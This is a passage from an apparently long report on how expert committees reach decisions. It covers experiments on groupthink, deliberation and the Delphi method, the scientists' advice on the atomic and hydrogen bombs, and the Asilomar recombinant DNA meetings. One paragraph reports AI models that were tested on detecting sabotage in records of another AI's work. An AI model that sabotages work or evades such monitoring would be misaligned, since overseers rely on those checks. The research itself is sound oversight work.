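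*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how, when most people share a bias, those who see the others' answers move towards the common values, so the answers cluster more tightly around the wrong figure. A government could then mistake the agreement for strong evidence.

Other experiments seem to contradict this. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants who estimated proportions over three rounds, and could see one another's answers, reduced their median error from 11.9 to 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. Page's identity explains how both results can be right. The three advisers who guessed 6, 9 and 18 months when the answer was 10 had an average squared error of 27, and their mean estimate was 11. If they see one another's guesses and all switch to 11, the average squared error falls to 1. Every adviser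 except the one who said 9 is now more accurate, but a government that averages their answers still gets 11.

The collective estimate does sometimes improve, depending partly on who influences whom. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* reports experiments in which it improved significantly when everyone was connected to the same number of people. The results were different in centralised networks, where a few people have many more connections than the rest, as when a committee waits to hear what its famous chair thinks. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of data from 2,885 people, suggests that the pattern of first answers matters too. A member who moves towards the rest of the committee improves the collective estimate if she was wildly wrong and they were nearly right, but worsens it if she was the only one who was right.

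### Groupthink

The most famous theory of why committees make bad decisions came from historical cases. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis studied American foreign-policy disasters such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He used "groupthink" to mean that members of a close-knit group can want unanimity so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. In his account of the Bay of Pigs, President Kennedy's advisers kept their doubts to themselves and took one another's silence for agreement. Janis thought the danger was greatest when a cohesive group was under stress, cut off from outside opinion and led by someone who promoted his own solution.

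Janis knew how each case had ended when he chose it, so his theory needed independent tests, and these have supported only parts of it. In a 1977 experiment by M. L. Flowers, student teams considered fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions when their leader announced a preference early and discouraged alternatives. The team's cohesion made no difference. Tetlock and colleagues reached a similar result in 1992 by coding historians' accounts of real decisions. Faulty procedures predicted groupthink, but cohesion and outside threats did not. A 1993 review by Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller found little support for the theory as a whole.

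Even the original cases are disputed. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam using documents that were not public when Janis wrote. He concluded that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had worried above all about the political consequences for themselves. If so, their advisers' wish to agree was not the main problem, and a better-run meeting might not have changed the outcome. The best-supported part of Janis's theory is that leaders sway a group when they state their own view early. It is also the easiest part to act on, because a chair can speak last.

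### When discussion helps

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a public event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone had 20 seconds to write down each answer. They then formed groups of five to answer four of the questions together, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

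The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. This improvement did not come only from having a second chance to think, since second answers to the four questions that nobody had discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory and asked them how their groups had reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7, well above their ratings for averaging their estimates.

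The benefit appeared only when the answers of three or more groups were averaged. The answer from one group of five was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and averaging two groups was no better than averaging ten people. Discussion made the answers within each group more alike but moved different groups further apart, so averaging across groups cancelled more of the error. A government could use this by giving the same question to four panels that do not confer with one another. It would also need to vary the evidence so that the panels did not share the same errors.

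Discussion can also improve the judgement of individual participants. In the 1996 study of wisdom by Staudinger and Baltes, 122 pairs of people who already knew each other answered the Berlin group's questions about difficult life problems. People who talked a problem over with their partner, then had time to think alone before answering, scored almost one standard deviation higher than people who answered in the usual way. People who only imagined such a conversation gained about as much. These results count against the idea that other people's opinions dilute wisdom. But participants answered individually, so the experiment is closer to a minister consulting a trusted friend than to a committee that has to agree on a text.

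### Collective intelligence

Some groups may be better than others at almost any task. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and they called the common factor collective intelligence. It predicted a group's performance on a further task, such as playing draughts against a computer, better than the average or highest intelligence of the group's members did. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes and when they took more equal turns at speaking.

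Two groups of researchers challenged this in 2017. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies, in which the members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and doubted that they contained a single general factor. In 2021 Woolley and colleagues, led by Christoph Riedl, responded with an analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. It supported the general factor and found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Because several of the original researchers took part, an independent team would need to repeat the analysis to settle the matter. Until then, a government has good reason to appoint able people and a weaker reason to prefer those who also let others speak.

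### Procedures that make groups better

If a group's members write down their estimates before they meet, the group has a record of opinions that discussion may later change, and it can go back to their average if the discussion goes badly. But members would do better to exchange facts before they reveal their preferences to each other. In 2010 Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt reported that people who learned others' preferences at the outset gave less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions.

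Stasser and colleagues found in later experiments that groups also brought up facts known to only one member more often when everyone knew each member's speciality. Winquist and Larson (1998) showed the importance of such facts in *Information pooling*, where groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information its members discussed, and not on how much they discussed what everyone already knew.

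Members' beliefs about their task can also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and met to discuss it. Groups that thought they had enough evidence to solve the crime found the culprit more often than groups that thought they could only make a judgement. A committee may therefore share more information if its chair asks a question that has an answer, such as whether a model can break into hospital computers, than if she asks whether the model is acceptable.

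The Delphi method keeps the members of a group apart. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Experts answer questions anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts revise their own over several rounds. In an early trial in 1951, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from about 170 to 360, but nobody found out whether the final answers were accurate.

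Gene Rowe and George Wright later reviewed experiments on Delphi panels in which researchers could check the answers. The panels did better than the average of independent estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Lorenz's students also answered anonymously over several rounds, but they saw only numbers and gained no accuracy as a group, whereas the groups at the public event could hear one another's arguments. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but together they suggest that a Delphi coordinator should circulate reasons along with the figures. Anonymity hides who is the specialist on each point, but the coordinator can reduce this problem by labelling each comment with its author's field.

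A chair can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the leading option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Genuine disagreement may work better. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all first preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that started out divided chose the best candidate more often, even when none of their members had first preferred that candidate. Stasser and Titus had expected the same benefit in 1985 and did not see it, but they had only 18 divided groups.

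### Groups of AI models

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, answer questions separately and then exchange short messages until they agreed. The models counted discs in a jar, reviewed research papers, looked for sabotage in records of another AI's work, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup. On all four tasks, the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the models' first answers. On the disc and paper-review tasks, the researchers also tested groups of three copies of one model, which is impossible with human participants. Discussion did not make these groups more accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna had also found that copies of one model add little variety.

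On three of the four tasks, one of the models did better alone than the mixed group, as the dilution objection predicts. However, the best model changed with the task. Google's model was best at counting discs and forecasting football but worst of the three at detecting sabotage, so its record with the discs would have been a poor reason to give it sole charge of the most dangerous job.

Better rules can also make up for weaker models. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, divided a puzzle's 16 clues among copies of a small model, so that no copy could solve it alone. When the copies' reports covered only some of the clues, they solved the puzzle 26% of the time. When the reports covered every clue and a program checked each report against the original clues, they solved it every time. Their success rate was 58 percentage points higher than that of a model almost nine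 times as large working without these rules. In other tasks, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from such rules, because it could do the same work unaided.

These results apply only to groups of AI agents. Han says the experiments are not evidence that AI agents share human psychology. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between humans and weaker AI models.

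### From students to officials

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public with little time and little at stake. At least one finding, that groups concentrate on facts their members already share, also holds under more demanding conditions. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* describes research in which trained decision-makers working on diagnoses did the same. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, participants had identical goals and were paid according to the choice they made, but the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. The problem applies to officials as much as to students, because a fact known to several members has more chances to be mentioned than a fact known to only one.

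The laboratory results may be too pessimistic in some ways. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups try to identify the guilty suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included acquaintances did best when members had different ones. An established committee might therefore pool its knowledge better than students who have just met. Stasser and Titus also designed their task to be as misleading as possible, and nobody knows how often the facts about a real technology are divided among committee members in such a misleading way. Groups did well when everyone had the full information, and officials usually have weeks to prepare and staff who can give every member the same file.

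Political pressure probably makes group decisions worse. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that people conform more when they are looking after their own interests, and that the group then decides less well. An adviser whose next job depends on the minister has such an incentive. The students choosing a president had no reason to withhold information, but an official who wants a project approved can leave out a damaging fact that only she knows. Asking for private estimates or appointing a devil's advocate will not necessarily reveal it.

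## Historical record: scientists' advice on nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1954

Between 1945 and 1954, scientists advised the American government on whether to drop the atomic bomb, how to control it afterwards and whether to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. No laboratory experiment can reproduce the stakes of these decisions. The government has since declassified most of the scientists' reports, so historians can compare the advice with what happened.

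### Two panels in June 1945

In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise him on atomic energy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists its members, who included the science administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, and James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the committee's official function, which covered publicity, postwar research and legislation, but did not mention whether to drop the bomb. Members seem to have treated that decision as largely settled. On 31 May they agreed that the best target would be an important war plant surrounded by workers' houses, according to Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005). Over lunch they discussed a harmless demonstration, but rejected it because the bomb might fail, or the Japanese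 might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area.

The committee's Scientific Panel consisted of the physicists Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was designed. On 16 June 1945 the panel wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

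Five days earlier, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory had recommended the opposite. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed setting off the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the Allied nations. The group thought that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. For readers who considered such an agreement hopeless, they argued that an arms race would begin the morning after the first explosion, so the United States should delay that explosion and use the time to extend its lead. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four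 years later, in August 1949.

The panel and Franck's group knew the same physics but had different priorities. The panel sided with colleagues who cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon, while Franck's group put international control first. They also made different guesses about how Japan and the Soviet Union would react, which physicists had no special way of knowing. The panel admitted that it had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that its members had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan. Historians who have since read the intercepted Japanese cables still disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered without the bomb.

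The Interim Committee sided with its own panel on 21 June, according to OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, a US government history. Stimson may never have seen the Franck Report. Arthur Compton, who sent it to Stimson's office with a note of his own doubts, directed the Chicago laboratory and also sat on the panel that disagreed with the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, later recalled feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). Committee members could deliver dissent more easily, but it was no more effective. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, asked in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (1945) for Japan to have two or three days' warning, but the Japanese got no specific warning about the new weapon.

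Truman followed the panel's advice where it agreed with his plans and largely ignored the rest. Even the advice he followed probably changed little. Burr quotes the historian Robert Norris, who describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. The panel had also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and asking how they could cooperate. The Interim Committee agreed that Truman should tell Stalin, but at Potsdam in July Truman mentioned only a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

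### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Franck's group had offered early ideas for international control. Inspectors could ration uranium ore or account for every pound mined, and processors could dilute the dangerous isotopes to make them useless for bombs. In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to develop an American policy. The committee passed the detailed work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were Oppenheimer, two industrial executives and Chester Barnard, the president of a telephone company. In March they produced the Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

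The consultants worked together for about two months, visited the plants and reached unanimous agreement. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist, so he began by teaching the others the physics, which gave him great influence over what they believed. The group resembled the laboratory groups that shared information well, because everyone knew who the specialist was and technical constraints ruled out many answers.

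The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors of nationally owned plants would have to work out what each government intended. The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous activities itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium mines, own the plants that separated uranium isotopes, and run the reactors that made plutonium. Countries could still do research, produce medical isotopes and run reactors that posed little danger. Any national uranium mine or separation plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not need to prove what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants on their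 own territory.

The design still required trust. Warning that a government had seized plants would be useful only if other countries acted on it, and that government could still make bombs. The consultants also relied partly on diluting, or "denaturing", nuclear fuel, and in April 1946 a group of scientists clarified that this could not provide adequate safety on its own. Even so, replacing a question about intentions with one about who owned a plant was an advance, and supporters of an international agency for AI still cite it.

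Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept international ownership but added punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, after controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were set up, and it refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

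Baruch's additions made agreement harder, and Acheson thought they achieved little, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules. But the original version might well have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. Under either version, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs. The consultants had solved much of the technical problem of control but had no way to make Stalin accept that arrangement.

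### The meeting of October 1949

The Soviet test of August 1949 led Edward Teller, Lawrence and several politicians to demand an all-out programme to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb releases energy by fusing light atoms, whereas an atomic bomb splits heavy ones. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. Eight members met in Washington that October: Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi, the physicists Isidor Rabi and Lee DuBridge, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, and Oliver Buckley and Hartley Rowe from industry. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Sweden.

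The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended producing more nuclear material and doing more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use. It also favoured the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its efficiency. Its members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

In the design they considered, an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, with the help of tritium, a form that was very hard to make. Only a full test could show whether a particular model worked. But they thought "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once ignition worked, adding deuterium could make the bomb as large as anyone could carry.

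Six of the eight estimated that the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power of the energy. A bomb 100 times as powerful would therefore devastate about 22 times the area, and one 1,000 times as powerful would devastate about as much as 100 existing bombs dropped on separate places. The committee could therefore doubt whether the Super would be cheaper for the damage it did, and could suggest that a large stock of atomic bombs would be a comparable means of retaliation.

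All eight hoped that nobody would develop the weapon, and agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that time. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce it. Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley and Oppenheimer wanted an unconditional commitment. They wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide", that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that refusing would set an example. Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a weaker commitment. They wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect preparations that reached the testing stage. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) says that Fermi reluctantly concluded the United States would have to build the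 bomb if the Soviet Union did.

### How the committee reached agreement

The Department of Energy's *Research*, part of the official history of the AEC, describes the discussion in unusual detail. The committee questioned the diplomat George Kennan about the Soviet Union and heard from military leaders, including General Omar Bradley, who said that the Super's main advantage would be psychological. Hans Bethe discussed whether it would work, but he had already decided not to join Teller's project. Robert Serber came to speak for Lawrence, but distanced himself from the Super and privately thought the existing design would never work. Teller was away, and his ally Luis Alvarez was elsewhere in the building. None of the scientific witnesses in this account argued for an all-out programme.

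Opinions also changed. About a week earlier, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose exploration of this weapon". Lilienthal, who now chaired the AEC, thought that a substantial minority had leaned towards the Super on the Saturday, and that the committee might have supported it without Conant's firm opposition. Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer that he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against the programme. Nobody has established whether Oppenheimer discussed the letter with the rest of the committee.

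The committee may have changed its mind because Conant had better arguments, because members deferred to him and Oppenheimer, or for both reasons. The agreement still held in December, when the committee reviewed the question and Oppenheimer reported that nobody wished to change position. But the AEC's general manager had doubted that the committee could settle such broad issues over a weekend, and had suggested that a separate panel study them for several weeks. A longer inquiry with Teller and Seaborg present would have tested the conclusion better.

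Galison and Bernstein warn against dividing the scientists into two fixed camps. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and supported it again before turning against it in October 1949. Seaborg signed the Franck Report against a surprise atomic attack in 1945, when Oppenheimer and Fermi saw no alternative to using the bomb, but in 1949 he, unlike them, was inclined to go ahead with the Super. In either year, a government could have obtained the advice it wanted by choosing which eminent scientists to ask.

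### Truman's decision

The AEC's five members split three to two. Lilienthal (1949) set out their views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a memorandum to Truman that November. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed building the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controls and, if that failed, to go ahead with the military's agreement. Dean thought that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and shake the confidence of allies in western Europe.

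Smyth, the only scientist among the five, was the most modest about his own judgement. He wrote that after eight years of studying such questions he was "keenly aware of my lack of special competence", and he doubted that even the wisest people could predict events. He favoured refusal partly because Truman could reverse it more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. David Collingridge later made the same kind of argument for reversible decisions about technology in general. In this case, however, delay carried a risk, since all five commissioners agreed that matching a determined Soviet effort would require vigorous action at once.

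Truman consulted Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Acheson, who was now Secretary of State. Acheson reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy, wanted the programme. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When his advisers said they could, he replied that the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work would go ahead. The scientists' proposal depended on distinguishing whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb from what would follow if it did, and Truman's question covered only the first.

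### The Teller-Ulam design

Calculations in 1950 suggested that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller had expected and would probably not burn even then. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, in which energy from an atomic explosion compresses the fusion fuel before igniting it. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested the first device of this type, code-named Mike, which exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT. The committee had been right to doubt the old design and right that a concerted effort would probably succeed. It had given even odds or better of success within five years, and the test came three years after that estimate.

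Oppenheimer supported the new design. At his security hearing in 1954 he called the 1951 programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". His support fits poorly with his advice in 1949, when the majority objected mainly to a bomb of unlimited size that could kill civilians on a vast scale. A design that worked better made that danger more likely. By 1951, however, Truman had settled the policy, and Soviet physicists might also find such a simple design. It is hard to tell how much of the 1949 objection was moral and how much came from low expectations of the design available then.

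### The hearing of 1954

Strauss, who had been on the losing side of the AEC's vote in 1949, became its chairman in 1953. That December the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would feel more secure if public matters were in other hands. Two board members found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed them. The AEC then voted four to one against him, with Smyth dissenting. The majority relied on his associations and character and did not condemn his advice. In 2022 the US Secretary of Energy cancelled the decision, calling the process flawed.

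The AEC distinguished between Oppenheimer's advice and his character, but this probably did little to reassure other advisers, because the charges had included his advice. Scientists who expect their recommendations to come up in a security hearing have a reason to agree with whoever is likely to run it. Nobody knows how many later advisers kept quiet, but at least one, Smyth, did not.

### Would restraint have been safe?

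The physicist Herbert York defended the committee after the government declassified the committee's report in 1974. York had been the first director of Livermore, the weapons laboratory that Teller campaigned for. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* compares actual events with two alternatives in which the United States refuses to build the Super but the Soviet Union goes ahead.

| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
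|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, the United States starts a crash programme after August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got some of its energy from fusion. York argues that the Americans would have needed no more time than they took after 1950, and perhaps less, because they would have had better computers and results from the booster tests. In the worst case, they would have been about five months behind. He thinks that delay would hardly have mattered, because turning a test device into a large stockpile takes years and American factories had more capacity. The United States could also have relied on a purely atomic bomb of 500,000 tons,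 which it tested in November 1952. Mike would have destroyed an area only about seven times as large as that bomb would, by the two-thirds rule.

York's most probable alternative depends on the Soviet Union being slower without Mike as an example. He suggests that Soviet scientists learned from Mike that a better design existed, and perhaps something about that design from the fallout. Later evidence weakens this argument. Soviet physicists had been studying hydrogen bombs since the 1940s with the help of espionage, and Andrei Sakharov had proposed the design behind the 1953 test by the end of 1948. Yuli Khariton, who directed the main Soviet weapons laboratory, later denied that his colleagues had learned anything useful from Mike's fallout. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But the Soviet government formally ordered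 the construction of hydrogen bombs less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, so his decision may have sped up an existing programme.

This evidence weakens the hope of leading by example more than it weakens the committee's claim about security. The majority had allowed for the Soviet Union going ahead, and in York's worst plausible case it did so at full speed. Dean's objection is harder for York to answer, because it concerned fear and prestige as well as military strength. The Soviet launch of the first satellite in 1957 alarmed many Americans and their allies, although the overall military balance still favoured the United States. A Soviet superbomb with no American equivalent might have caused a worse panic, even if York's figures were right.

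York put the chance that restraint would have prevented or limited superbombs at much less than even, but thought the benefit large enough to justify a small risk. If the chance was one in ten, restraint was worth trying only if the benefit of success would have been more than nine times the harm from failure. York thought failure would have done very little harm, so he could accept long odds. Someone who thought failure might have split the Western alliance could accept his whole technical account and still agree with Truman. York makes a good case that restraint would have been militarily survivable, but he cannot show that it would have achieved much.

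### Competence and enforcement

Some of the committee's advice went beyond its members' expertise. They were as well qualified as anyone to judge whether the Super would work, and their forecast was good. Their claims about Soviet behaviour and world opinion had no comparable basis, and their scientific knowledge gave them no special right to decide how many civilian deaths a deterrent could justify. But the AEC had asked them whether the nation would use such a weapon and what its military value would be. Nobody else was obviously better qualified to answer the moral question, and an adviser who described the weapon without mentioning whom it would kill would have left out something Truman needed to know. The members could have made their report easier to use by marking where their expertise ended, as Oppenheimer and Fermi had done in 1945.

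Truman could have enforced a refusal inside the United States, at least for a time, by denying the programme money and laboratories, but he had no such control over the Soviet Union. Unlike the Baruch Plan, a ban on testing superbombs would not have required access to Soviet mines. The committee had said that nobody could be sure a design worked without a full test, and American aircraft had already picked up fallout from the first Soviet atomic bomb. In 1952 a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer used similar reasoning to suggest postponing Mike while the government sought an agreement not to test. The government refused, so nobody learned how Stalin would have responded. If he had agreed and then cheated, the United States would probably have detected the explosion, but its only practical remedies would have been to start its own programme late or to threaten war.

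## Historical record: committees on genetic engineering, embryos and dangerous viruses

The General Advisory Committee could only advise Truman on nuclear weapons, and he overruled it. In the 1970s, however, biologists who feared their own experiments could stop the work themselves.

### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg for help.

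Berg and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974. In July they asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

Berg's group could not enforce this pause, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everybody observed it. The unilateralist's curse makes that surprising, since any one laboratory could have broken the pause. It helped that the pause had an end in sight, because the group had also called for an international meeting early the next year. Biologists also wanted the credit for publishing first, and they could not have earned it by breaking the pause without revealing that they had done so.

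### The meeting at Asilomar

The Asilomar meeting took place in February 1975 at a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives the attendance as 155 people, including 21 journalists. The organisers invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, people who knew about its hazards, and people chosen by the session chairs. Berg had the final say on whom to invite.

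Participants disagreed widely about the danger, but the organisers found a way to proceed without settling the disagreement. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* proposed matching the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. Its four levels of containment ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria and viruses that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments were too dangerous to do with the facilities of the time. The organisers admitted that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", and expected to revise them up or down.

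The scheme offered several levels of containment instead of a choice between allowing and banning an experiment. Biologists who disagreed about whether an experiment was risky could settle on a middle level, which was a sensible precaution. By contrast, the compromise of releasing an AI model to a few thousand firms was worse than either side's plan.

The meeting also provides some evidence against the dilution objection. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote a one-page minority report insisting that researchers first develop safer organisms to carry the DNA. The rest of his working group thought existing precautions for tumour viruses were enough for most experiments. The next day the whole group endorsed using both physical barriers and weakened organisms, as did the final statement.

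The approval process on the last morning was less impressive. The organisers had stayed up writing a statement, and Berg had until noon to get it approved. Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique, objected that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had helped to start the pause and now wanted it to end. Berg and colleagues called the acceptance nearly unanimous. But people voted by raising their hands in front of their colleagues, minutes before a deadline, so their opinions were not independent and the size of the majority is weak evidence that it was right.

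Many participants also lacked the most relevant expertise. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one panel which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they probably had too little experience. The organisers wrote that the biologists who build recombinant molecules generally do not study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists looked more closely at K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, and dismissed the fear that it could become a dangerous gut pathogen. A panel with more specialists in infection might have reached that conclusion sooner.

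The scientists had motives besides caution. On the third evening, a group of lawyers told them about negligence, liability and the government agencies that might take over. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, recalled the warning that if scientists did not take the lead, "there would be others who would step in" (Michigan Public, 2025). Fredrickson thinks their talk made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

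### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The day after the conference ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976. They were not law, but the government paid for most of the research, so scientists who broke them could lose their funding. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that in 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. Fredrickson, then director of NIH, imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though some submitted their plans voluntarily.

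The RAC relaxed its rules as evidence of safety accumulated, but slowly at first. Walters blames the slow start on the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear process for revision, so any proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. By 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, was complaining that the committee had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. After that it moved quickly. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, and from 1980 many of the researchers using it had to notify only a local safety board (Congressional Research Service, 1982). NIH lowered the containment requirements that November, and in July 1981 the RAC voted to exempt research with K-12 and a few similar organisms. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

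The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) lasted much longer than the fears that created it. It took on reviewing experiments in human gene therapy, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to approve. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed abolishing the RAC and leaving approval to the FDA, which had statutory authority. The RAC survived that proposal with less power. Hammond (2020) records in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* that a successor committee replaced it in December 2019, and complains that few people outside American science noticed.

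### Whether Asilomar succeeded

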